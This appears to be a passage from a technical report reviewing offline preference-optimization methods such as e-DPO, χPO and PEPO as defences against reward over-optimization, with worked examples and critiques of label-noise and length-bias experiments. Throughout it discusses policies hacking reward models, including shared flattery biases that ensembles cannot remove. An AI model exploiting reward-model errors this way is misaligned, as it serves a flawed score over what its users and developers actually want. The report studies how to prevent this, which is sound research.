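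However, the swap is only valid if S is convex, meaning it also contains every weighted average of its members. A finite list of different reward models is not convex, and the theorem fails in the two-response example. At β = 1, the optimal policies for the two rewards are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), which are equally far from the reference. The theorem would select one of these, but each has a negative advantage under the other reward, so the reference does better than both. The theorem holds once the weighted averages are added to S, because the equal average scores both responses 0.5 and its optimal policy is the reference. For an ensemble of separate models, Theorem 2 is therefore better read as a motivation for the training loss than as a guarantee.

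### A distillation loss with a forward KL term

The loss that Fisch and colleagues train with relaxes the theorem:

L = min over r in S of L_distill(r, π) + γ · E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

L_distill is the squared-error loss from d-DPO, and γ sets the weight of the forward KL. When S contains several reward models, the method is called e-DPO, or pessimistic ensemble DPO.

The minimum in this loss selects the reward model whose margins the policy already matches best, not the one with the lowest scores. At the start of training every implicit margin is zero, so the best match is the model with the smallest squared margins, which is the least confident member of the ensemble. The training code takes the minimum separately for each batch, so different batches can pull the policy towards different models. Without the KL term, the policy could settle on any member of the ensemble, including a bad one, because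 nothing in the loss would keep it near the reference.

The KL term also adds a constraint that distillation lacks even with a perfect reward model. In the earlier example, the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β = 1. If the reward model scores the first response ln 3 (about 1.1) above the second, the distillation loss is zero whenever the first is three times as likely as the second, whatever the probability of the third.

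| Policy | Distillation loss | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.12 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) | 0 | 2.20 |

For the policy in the top row, the forward KL is 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.2), or 0.12. For the other policy, it is 0.4 log(0.4/0.03) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.01) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.96), or 2.20. Of all the policies with zero distillation loss, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has the lowest forward KL. The KL term keeps the combined probability of the compared pair at its reference level of 0.8, and the reward model determines the ratio within the pair.

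The direction of the KL divergence matters here. As the policy moves more probability to the third response, the forward KL rises without limit, because the other two responses have 80% of the probability under the reference. The reverse KL never exceeds log(1/0.2), about 1.6, even if the policy gives those two responses no probability.

Any γ above zero rules out the drifted policy as a minimum, but a small γ only weakly penalizes it. Fisch and colleagues raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, and later found that a constant value worked about as well. At γ = 0.01, going from the drifted policy to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) lowers the loss by only 0.02, as much as correcting a margin that is off by 0.14, so in a short run the optimizer could easily correct the margins instead. A large γ shrinks the margins too. At γ = 10, the best margin in the example falls from 1.10 to 0.56.

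The forward KL is, up to a constant, the average of −log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the reference. Adding it therefore amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those responses, and training remains supervised.

This loss is pessimistic even with a single reward model. Proposition 4 of the same paper shows that minimizing it is equivalent to choosing the policy with the lowest forward KL among all policies whose margins are within some average squared distance λ of the reward model's. The loss therefore selects the most conservative policy in a neighbourhood of the reward model rather than one that matches it exactly. But when the reward model has a strong bias, most rewards in that neighbourhood share it. The KL term can absorb small errors in the margins and prevent drift, but handling a large systematic error requires reward models that do not all share it.

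### Building an ensemble that disagrees

Researchers first tested reward ensembles on language models in online RLHF. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They measured the results with a "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done.

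Each of these rules almost always beat a single reward model. When the researchers sampled many responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization, while the mean showed some when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. The ensemble and the KL penalty seem to serve different purposes, which is consistent with the e-DPO loss, where both appear.

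How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and his co-authors compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles generalized better, and both kinds beat individual reward models. But policies could hack even the better ensembles, because all the members made similar errors.

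*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this limit. If the ensemble members' errors are independent and unbiased, adding members brings the policy closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the policy converges just as reliably to the optimum for their biased average.

For example, suppose five reward models all overrate flattering responses by 1 point, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.45 but leaves the flattery bonus at 1. Taking the minimum lowers every response's score by about 1.2 on average, flattering or not, so the bonus remains. A variance penalty doesn't remove it either, because the bonus is the same in all five models.

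Pretraining several networks to get diverse errors takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs much less, a single 1.3-billion-parameter network with three linear output heads. In PPO runs, it reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. This is encouraging, but the heads use the same hidden representation, so I expect them to share any error that comes from it. Fisch and colleagues tried to get variety with little extra compute by using checkpoints from different stages of one reward model's training, and saw no gain.

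The e-DPO ensemble instead deliberately varies a known bias. It uses five reward models, each trained on a subset of the training comparisons in which the longer response won in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of pairs, so the models score length differently. The method did best where the training labels favoured short answers and the evaluation did not. Developers can only do this for a bias they already suspect and can measure. Length is easy to count, but varying sycophancy this way would require someone to label sycophantic responses first.

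### Turning disagreement into a lower score

The three rules that Coste and colleagues compared look like unrelated heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. They replace the single score of a response with a distribution p of possible rewards, which an ensemble can approximate. An imagined adversary may then choose a worse distribution Q, but pays a price of β times its KL divergence from p. The resulting pessimistic reward is

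r̃(x, y) = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary's best choice is to reweight each possible reward r in p by exp(−r/β). This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy with the sign of the reward reversed. When β is very large, the adversary must stay close to p, so r̃ is close to the mean, and when β is near zero, r̃ is close to the lowest reward in the ensemble. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the mean minus the variance penalty.

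For example, if eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| β | Pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, where the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

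That default looks risky for the methods this report covers, which often use a β of 0.1 or less. At β = 0.01, a response with a standard deviation of only 0.2 loses 2 points. The same paper allows the adversary a coefficient separate from β, which offline training probably needs.

In principle, developers could compute r̃ for every response before policy training and store the differences as margins, without changing the d-DPO loss. They would first have to remove each member's arbitrary offset, such as by subtracting its average score for the prompt. Taking the worst case separately for each response is stricter than Fisch and colleagues' objective, which uses a single worst-case reward for the whole policy, because the average of the lowest scores can't exceed the lowest average score.

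The derivation comes without training experiments, and uncertainty alone doesn't require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment, which averages over the unknown reward, leads to β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. This is higher than the mean reward, so uncertainty raises the score. The pessimistic version rests on a judgment that overrating responses does more harm than missing good ones, which seems reasonable when optimization favors overrated responses.

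*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes a single reward model pessimistic by fine-tuning it to give lower scores where it might be exploited. It reports that policies trained on this model avoid reward hacking without a KL penalty, in contrast to the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. The penalty is harder to drop in offline distillation, which also uses the forward KL to control probability that the pairs leave undetermined.

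### Pessimistic DPO and DPO with a supervised loss

The forward KL term doesn't require a reward model, so Fisch and colleagues also add it directly to the DPO loss and call the result pessimistic DPO, or p-DPO. By the same argument as before, the resulting policy is the closest to the reference among all policies whose DPO loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. Increasing a margin from large to infinite barely lowers that loss, so p-DPO favors a finite margin with less drift from the reference.

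Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrive at nearly the same loss by a different route. Their adversary picks a reward that fits the preference data well but makes the policy look poor compared with some baseline policy. For a given policy π, it minimizes

L_BT(r) + η · { E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss on the data and η sets how much the adversary may sacrifice fit. The policy then maximizes this minimum. Swapping the two steps, solving for the policy and substituting the implicit reward gives

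L = L_DPO + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y|x)]

If the baseline is the reference, this is p-DPO. Liu and colleagues instead use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so the extra term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those responses. They name the method RPO, but later papers call it DPO+SFT, which avoids confusion with NVIDIA's RPO. Unlike β, which only scales DPO's updates, the supervised term also changes their direction.

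The choice of baseline makes a large difference in the three-response example, where the only preference label is for the first response over the second. The table gives the policy that minimizes each loss at β = 1, with γ = 0.01 for losses with a forward KL term.

| Loss | Best policy |
|---|---|
| DPO | Second response at 0, first at anything above 0 |
| d-DPO with a margin of ln 3 | First response three times as likely as the second |
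| d-DPO with forward KL | About (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| DPO with forward KL | About (0.797, 0.003, 0.200) |
| DPO with supervised loss on the winner | (1, 0, 0) |

Both versions of the extra term prevent the drift to the third response. The forward KL also keeps DPO's margin finite, at about 5.5, but training on the winner does not, because its loss is lowest when the policy produces only the winner. With one preferred response per prompt, that means memorizing the dataset, and developers have to use a small weight or a short training run to avoid it.

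So a reward model isn't necessary for a finite margin or for preventing drift, but without one, p-DPO has no way to set the margin separately for each pair. In a simplified analysis of a single pair, Fisch and colleagues find that p-DPO's target is log(β/γ − 1), which depends only on β and γ and is therefore the same for a clear win and a near-tie. IPO's target is also constant, but the redundant third label that pulls IPO's scores together made almost no difference to p-DPO's solution in a small numerical test. In Fisch and colleagues' language-model experiments, though, p-DPO gave no benefit over the distillation methods.

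The two Zephyr models that Liu and colleagues trained with their version of DPO, each with about 7 billion parameters, did better on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 than the ones trained with plain DPO.

### Concentrability

Theorists of offline learning judge whether a method is robust to over-optimization using the average that defined global and partial coverage earlier. For a policy π, this average is the concentrability

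C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)]

where μ is again the data distribution. Concentrability equals 1 if the policy matches that distribution, and is large if the policy favours responses that the data rarely contains. If the three responses appear in the data with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a policy that always gives the first has a concentrability of 2.5, and one that always gives the third has a concentrability of 5.

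Concentrability bounds how much larger a reward model's error can be on a new policy's responses than on the data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the model's average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most √C(π) times its root-mean-square error on the data. This factor is 2 when concentrability is 4, but when concentrability is a million, the error can be up to a thousand times larger, so the model's accuracy on the data guarantees little about its accuracy on the policy's responses.

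A method has a single-policy guarantee if, for any comparison policy π*, the number of labels it needs to do nearly as well as π* depends only on C(π*). Gaps in the data then matter only if π* uses the missing responses. Under an all-policy guarantee, the number of labels depends on the largest C(π) among all candidate policies, which is the constant in global coverage. DPO needs global coverage, so it has only an all-policy guarantee.

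Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for their method, but the proof needs the set of candidate rewards to be convex or to satisfy a similar condition. Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues has the same requirement. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that language models don't meet this requirement, and construct a case in which DPO+SFT fails without it. They count the p-DPO loss as an instance of the same approach.

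### Chi-squared preference optimization

Because the error depends on concentrability, Huang and colleagues penalize it directly. If the reference policy generated the data, C(π) equals 1 + 2D, where D is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference. The KL divergence is a weaker penalty because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ rather than the ratio itself, as the chi-squared divergence does.

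They add a chi-squared penalty to the RLHF objective alongside the KL penalty and repeat the derivation of DPO. The partition term cancels as before, and the only change is that the logarithm becomes

φ(w) = w + log w, where w = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) uses the loss −log σ(βφ(w⁺) − βφ(w⁻)) for each pair, with the margin clipped to a fixed range. Implementing it requires changing one line of DPO code.

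The change has a large effect on unlikely responses. A reward advantage of R can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone, but only by up to about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. In the earlier case of a one-in-a-million response with a 2-point reward advantage, the optimal RLHF policy at β = 0.1 gives that response more than 99% of the time. The optimal χPO policy makes it only about 18 times as likely, or about 18 in a million. This does little harm if the high score is a mistake, but it forgoes most of the gain if the score is right.

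Huang and colleagues use an example with four responses to show why this helps. A safe response has a reward of 0.5, and the reference model gives it half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. The fourth response also has a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data. There is then no evidence of which one is good, so the fitted reward may rank the bad one above the good one.

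With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the DPO policy for the mistaken reward gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. The χPO policy for the same reward gives it about 0.5% of the time and nearly always gives the safe response. Raising β also protects DPO, but DPO then learns too little from correct rewards. Huang and colleagues show that no setting of β gives DPO a trade-off comparable to χPO's.

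An explicit reward model wouldn't have helped here, because the data contains no information about the rare responses. Distilling the mistaken reward exactly would reproduce DPO's policy. But an explicit reward model is compatible with the chi-squared penalty. The cancellation works for any reward, so developers could train βφ(w₁) − βφ(w₂) to match a reward model's margin. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that uses both.

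The guarantee for χPO holds for general sets of policies and needs no convexity. With a suitable β, the shortfall against any comparison policy π* is at most of the order of

V · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the size of the implicit reward margins. The exponential factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the formula describes how the error scales and can't tell developers how many labels they need. Choosing the best β also requires knowing C(π*). Without that knowledge, C(π*) moves outside the square root and the bound gets worse.

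In the three-response example, the policy that makes the winner very unlikely still has a χPO margin of 6.9 between the first two responses, because w is nearly zero for very unlikely responses, so φ(w) is nearly log w. The loss before clipping is about 0.001, as it was under DPO. This policy is excluded by the assumption that the implicit rewards of any two responses, labelled or not, differ by at most V. Clipping the margins of training pairs doesn't enforce this limit for responses outside the data.

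A more practical problem is that the proof assumes the reference policy generated the responses, but developers often train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4. A response can then be common in the data but rare under the reference policy, and χPO treats it as uncertain even though the labels cover it well.

### PEPO

Barla and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), avoids this assumption by measuring uncertainty through disagreement between policies. It divides the preference data into L separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To save memory, the policies share one frozen network and differ only in small sets of added weights. During generation, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy assigns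 it, after correcting for each policy's overall level on that prompt.

The minimum helps when the members drift in different directions. Suppose there are four possible responses, the first is the labelled winner, and two members assign probabilities of (0.3, 0, 0.65, 0.05) and (0.3, 0, 0.05, 0.65). Each gives an unlabelled response more probability than the winner. Without the correction, the minimum is (0.3, 0, 0.05, 0.05), which normalizes to (0.75, 0, 0.125, 0.125), so the ensemble gives the winner the most probability although neither member does. If both members had drifted to the third response, the minimum would have changed nothing. The decision-tree experiments of Rafailov and colleagues give some reason to expect members to drift in different directions, since repeated DPO runs there put the missing probability in very different places.

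The modified loss adds a small constant λ to the implicit margin inside σ, so each member needs a smaller margin to fit a label. In the theory, λ depends on the counts and effectively adds two comparisons that the response did not win, so a response that won three of four comparisons counts as having won three of six. This biases each member's estimate downwards, and the chance that all L members still overestimate a given preference is at most e^(−2L/7). In the experiments, λ was fixed at 0.1, and changing it made little difference.

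Theorem 3.3 gives PEPO a single-policy guarantee without any knowledge of the data distribution or of C(π*). For N comparisons, the shortfall against π* is at most of the order of

√(C(π*) · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N)

where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of responses. But the theorem covers only the tabular setting, in which every prompt and response has its own parameter and nothing learned about one carries over to another. With about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, the bound is meaningless for text. The theorem also calls for (7/2) · log(|X||A|²/δ) members, which would be more than 7,500 for such strings. The experiments used two to four. The theory supports the idea of taking a minimum over independent estimates, then, but it doesn't explain why so few are enough.

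Barla and colleagues isolated the effect of an unrepresentative reference in a test with three possible answers, where the best answer made up 93% of the data. When the reference matched the data, both χPO and PEPO outperformed DPO. When the reference gave the best answer a probability of only 0.00025, χPO discounted that answer's high estimated reward and chose a worse one, while PEPO still found the best answer. A forward KL penalty would presumably have the same problem as χPO, since it also anchors the policy to the reference rather than the data.

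The language model experiments used UltraFeedback for training. Each method was scored by how often its answers beat the starting model's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, as judged by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the lead over χPO is probably real. PEPO's win rate also levelled off over the epochs, while DPO's fell. This required three ensemble members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more members hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each member then trained on less data.

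The comparison has some weaknesses. Each figure comes from one random seed and from the epoch with the best win rate on the same test. The dataset also violates the assumptions behind χPO and DPO+SFT, which is realistic but favours PEPO. PEPO also draws on several models at generation time, which might improve answers even without pessimism. One hint of this comes from a variant that replaces the minimum with the members' average probability minus η times their standard deviation. The theory requires η = √(L − 1), about 1.4 for three members, but Barla and colleagues found that 0.1, which is close to plain averaging, worked better. They did not include reward distillation in the comparison, so it is unclear whether PEPO would beat an ensemble of explicit reward models.

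Early stopping might be a simpler remedy, but it can't rely on validation loss. Developers would usually stop when the loss on held-out preference pairs is lowest. When Barla and colleagues applied this rule to DPO, it selected a poor checkpoint, and better win rates went with higher validation losses. Judging sampled answers at each checkpoint would have located the peak win rate. An explicit reward model is one way to do this with little compute, provided the policy hasn't learned to exploit it.

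PEPO's biggest practical drawback is that it doesn't produce a single model. Normalizing the minimum exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so Barla and colleagues sample a response from one member and accept it with a probability that falls as the members disagree more. After several epochs, the sampler rejected almost everything, and one evaluation took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU. Applying the minimum to each next token instead cut this to 1.25 hours. All the win rates above use that version.

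Either way, every answer requires running all the members of the ensemble, and developers have no checkpoint to train further or use as the reference for another round. Barla and colleagues therefore suggest using PEPO only as the last stage of training. In e-DPO, by contrast, the ensemble only scores the training pairs, so developers can discard it once the policy is trained.

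## Testing the policy on clean, biased and noisy preferences

Reward distillation should make a policy less sensitive to faults in its preference data. Ordinary human labels can't test this well, because nobody knows which labels are wrong or how good the resulting policy really is. Researchers therefore replace the annotators with an oracle reward, a reward model whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. A typical test has four steps:

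1. Researchers train the oracle on human comparisons and use it to relabel the dataset.
2. They corrupt the relabelled data in a known way, for instance by flipping some of the labels.
3. They train every method on the corrupted data. Any reward model that a method distils also learns only from this data and never sees the oracle's scores.
4. They sample responses from each policy and score them with the oracle.

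### A length bias in the training pairs

Fisch and colleagues ran this kind of test on Reddit summaries. Their oracle preferred the longer summary (at least 10% more tokens) in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points.

The oracle still labels every pair, so the corruption comes from how the pairs are chosen. In the 20% set, a method can learn to prefer short summaries, although the oracle mildly favours long ones. The 60% set is close to the unselected data, and the 80% set exaggerates the oracle's preference for long summaries.

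Every policy and reward model started from PaLM-2-XS, a small version of a 2023 Google language model. The policies first learned from human-written summaries and then trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, about five passes over the data. The comparison covered DPO, IPO, p-DPO, d-DPO, e-DPO and dp-DPO, which adds the forward KL term to d-DPO but uses a single reward model.

When the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and e-DPO was generally the best. When it won in 70% or 80% of pairs, d-DPO did best and again beat DPO and IPO. These differences were significant at the 1% level, but the error bars reflect only the uncertainty from using a finite number of test samples. Fisch and colleagues found that the random seed made little difference in pilot runs, but they did not check this across all methods because of the cost.

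A finite target can't fully explain these gains, because IPO and p-DPO also have one and did no better than distillation. The separate margin for each pair seems to matter too, even though the reward model was trained on the same biased sample as the policy.

The ensemble's advantage comes from reward models whose length bias is opposite to that of the policy's training data. Fisch and colleagues trained the five reward models on subsets with different length biases, then recorded which model's margins the policy matched best on each example. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models that favoured long ones, and vice versa.

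The loss may produce this pattern automatically, because early in training it favours the member with the smallest margins. In the 20% set, the winner is usually the shorter summary. A reward model that favours short text scores the winner higher for both quality and length, so the margin is large. A reward model that favours long text rewards the winner's quality but penalises its length, so the margin is small and easier to match. The ensemble would then counteract whatever bias the data has, whether or not the oracle has the same bias. This helps in the 20% set, but in the 80% set it steers the policy towards short summaries, which the oracle scores lower. That would explain why the single reward model did better there.

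This diversity also reduces the amount of data available. The 20% set contains only 6,000 pairs in which the longer summary won, so a subset where it wins 80% of the time can hold at most 7,500 pairs.

More importantly, the bias in this experiment was planted, so it was already known which bias to vary. The checkpoint ensemble, which does not use that knowledge, brought no gain. The results for d-DPO and dp-DPO are therefore better evidence of how distillation would perform when nobody has noticed the bias.

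Fisch and colleagues also used a validation set to choose each method's settings and stopping point, trying seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants. This is fair to all the methods, but it compares them near their best points and doesn't show how quickly each one declines afterwards. Their training curves do show that, with and without a reward model, the forward KL term slowed both the fall in the probability of preferred responses and the growth in divergence from the reference.

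### Small gains without a planted bias

The advantage nearly disappeared when Fisch and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues without adding a bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, e-DPO beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, d-DPO in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, e-DPO won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while d-DPO won and lost 48.2% each. It would take roughly 4,700 comparisons to distinguish e-DPO's 2.8-point lead clearly from chance.

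Nath and colleagues tested e-DPO on uncertain labels, where soft targets should help most. They made two training sets of about 10,000 Reddit comparisons each, one with very different summaries that annotators judged confidently, and the other with similar summaries that they judged with low confidence. They then compared e-DPO and DPO with their own method, DRDO, on news articles, but not directly with each other. A lower number in the table means the method did better against DRDO.

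| Training pairs | DRDO's wins against e-DPO | DRDO's wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Confident labels | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| Uncertain labels | 79.0% | 79.8% |

Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so e-DPO shows no clear advantage over DPO on the uncertain labels. DRDO also did equally well against both methods on AlpacaEval.

### Random label noise

Zhang and colleagues retested d-DPO in 2026 with a different kind of corruption, random label flips. They reused the HH-RLHF dialogues that their golden reward model had relabelled, and trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policies on 4,700 prompts. Each win rate below is the average of how often the oracle scored the policy's response above the starting model's and how often it scored the policy's response above the preferred response in the dataset. For iterative DPO, the table gives the result after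 the third and final round.

| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| Robust DPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| d-DPO | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Without added noise, d-DPO leads DPO by only 1.3 points. With 2,500 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1 point on each method's win rate. DP3O's 4.7-point lead over DPO is more convincing. In an ablation, every mixture of hard and soft labels beat hard labels alone. Soft labels from an explicit reward model produced a better policy than soft labels from an implicit one.

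Iterative DPO did better than DP3O on the data without added noise, so the paper's table doesn't support the abstract's description of DP3O as "comparable to iterative DPO" in that setting. Iterative DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 61.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for DP3O, and raised the average oracle reward by 1.71, compared with 1.39 for DP3O. DP3O closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO.

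A further experiment helps explain the rest of that gap. Iterative DPO with fresh samples labelled by the policy's implicit reward reached 66.8%, 3.5 points above ordinary DPO. Labels from an explicit reward model added another 5.9 points, and replacing these hard labels with DP3O's soft ones raised the result to 74.3%. So fresh samples and soft labels can be combined, and the explicit reward model accounted for more of the gain than the sampling did.

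The noisy datasets contain more labels that contradict the oracle's ranking than their flip rates of 30% and 45% suggest. Zhang and colleagues drew the original labels at random from the oracle's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so about 30% already went against its ranking. Flipping 30% of the labels at random raises this share to 42%, and flipping 45% raises it to 48%.

Flipping a share ε of the labels changes a preference probability p to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which multiplies its distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. A 75% preference becomes 60% at ε = 0.3 and 52.5% at ε = 0.45. Averaging out the noise takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about 6 times as many at ε = 0.3 and 100 times as many at ε = 0.45.

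At 30% noise, DPO lost 14 points, d-DPO 9 and DP3O 8. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a reward model protects against bad labels. But robust DPO almost tied with d-DPO without using one. This method comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which assumes that labels flip at a known rate and corrects the loss accordingly:

L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here z is the implicit margin of the recorded winner. If ε equals the true flip rate, the average of this loss over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the unflipped label. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.3 throughout, the exact flip rate in the middle column of the table. Developers with real data would have to estimate the flip rate.

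Robust DPO also makes the runaway margin worse. DPO's updates on a pair fade as the margin widens, but at ε = 0.3 robust DPO's updates have a strength of 0.75 + σ(−z), which never falls below 0.75. The near-tie with d-DPO might therefore not last in a longer run, and these runs were very short. If each prompt supplied one pair, a single pass in batches of 64 would be about 73 updates, compared with 10,000 in the summarization experiment. The table mostly shows which methods learn well early on, before over-optimization would become visible.

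At 45% noise, the offline methods tied because none learned much. They beat their starting model only 52% to 54% of the time. Iterative DPO did far worse, beating its starting model only 17% of the time by the end. Its average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% and then 11.3%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this collapse to iterative DPO's use of hard labels from an inaccurate reward model. A reward model trained on nearly random labels should give small margins between responses. Distillation uses these margins as weak targets, whereas iterative DPO converts them into full-strength labels. Training on purely random preferences would probably have left the policy with a win rate near 50% against its starting point. The much lower win rate suggests that the reward model consistently gave higher scores to responses that the oracle rated lower, and that the policy moved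 towards those responses.

### Larger models and other sources of scores

Zhang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested them on public benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are win rates corrected for response length. The last two rows show averages across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Benchmark | Model | DPO | IPO | d-DPO | DP3O |
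|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B | 15.1 | 11.8 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B | 18.2 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Six-test average | Mistral-7B | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| Six-test average | Llama-3-8B | 63.5 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 65.3 |

Neither DPO nor d-DPO is consistently better. On AlpacaEval 2, d-DPO is ahead with Mistral and behind with Llama, and on the six tests the order is reversed for both models. DP3O does slightly better. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 18% has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 points. The paper reports a gain of 2.5 points over the strongest baseline for Mistral, but this is the lead over DPO, and the lead over d-DPO is only 1 point. The paper also takes its baseline results from earlier work on SimPO, which makes small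 differences harder to interpret.

All three methods reduced mathematical ability. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Llama model scored 46.3 before preference training, 38.7 after DPO, 41.8 after d-DPO and 43.3 after DP3O. The Mistral model's score also fell less with distillation than with DPO.

In the calibration experiment, a language model supplied the true preferences. The policy distilled from the explicit reward model beat the reference 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a trained judge and 70.4% for a prompted one. But the comparison leaves out DPO, so it can't show whether distillation still beats DPO when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The prompted judge's result is also odd, because that judge picked the right response in only 52.2% of pairs. Either its probabilities contain information that its accuracy doesn't reflect, or almost any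 training on these dialogues beats the reference in this evaluation.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took d-DPO's rewards from a different source, the GPT-4 ratings that come with UltraFeedback. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. d-DPO did not come first in any of these six comparisons. Their Rating DPO, which has the same form as ODPO with the rating gap as its offset, won three, and NVIDIA's RPO won one.

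The remaining two went to a method that adds the DPO loss to d-DPO's squared error:

L = −log σ(z) + (m − z)²/(2V)

They set V to 0.01. The derivative is then zero at z = m + 0.01 · σ(−z), less than 0.01 away from d-DPO's target. A difference this small can hardly explain better answers, so training settings are the more likely cause. To get good results with d-DPO, Viano and colleagues had to lower its learning rate to 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate they used for most other methods. In the Pythia experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for every method, so a better-tuned d-DPO might have done better there too.

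Viano and colleagues also corrupted the ratings by swapping the scores of the two responses in 10% or 30% of pairs. Rating DPO got worse quickly when its offset was four times the rating gap, but hardly changed when the offset equalled the gap. They ran this test only on their own method, where the preference label stays correct and a swapped rating only shrinks the update. The same swap would reverse the target in d-DPO, so the result doesn't apply to d-DPO.

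Other recent noise tests do not include reward distillation. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips up to 40% of the labels and compares its method with DPO, IPO and three variants designed for noise. It also tests noise corrections for reward models, which could naturally be combined with distillation. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO with two robust variants and finds that its own method outperforms the others as noise increases.

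### Bad labels and reward hacking

Resistance to bad labels is only one part of resistance to reward hacking. Randomly flipped labels are easier to handle than a shared bias, such as a liking for flattery, because they favour no particular type of response and average out with enough data. A policy therefore can't gain by adapting its style to them, as it could with a shared bias.

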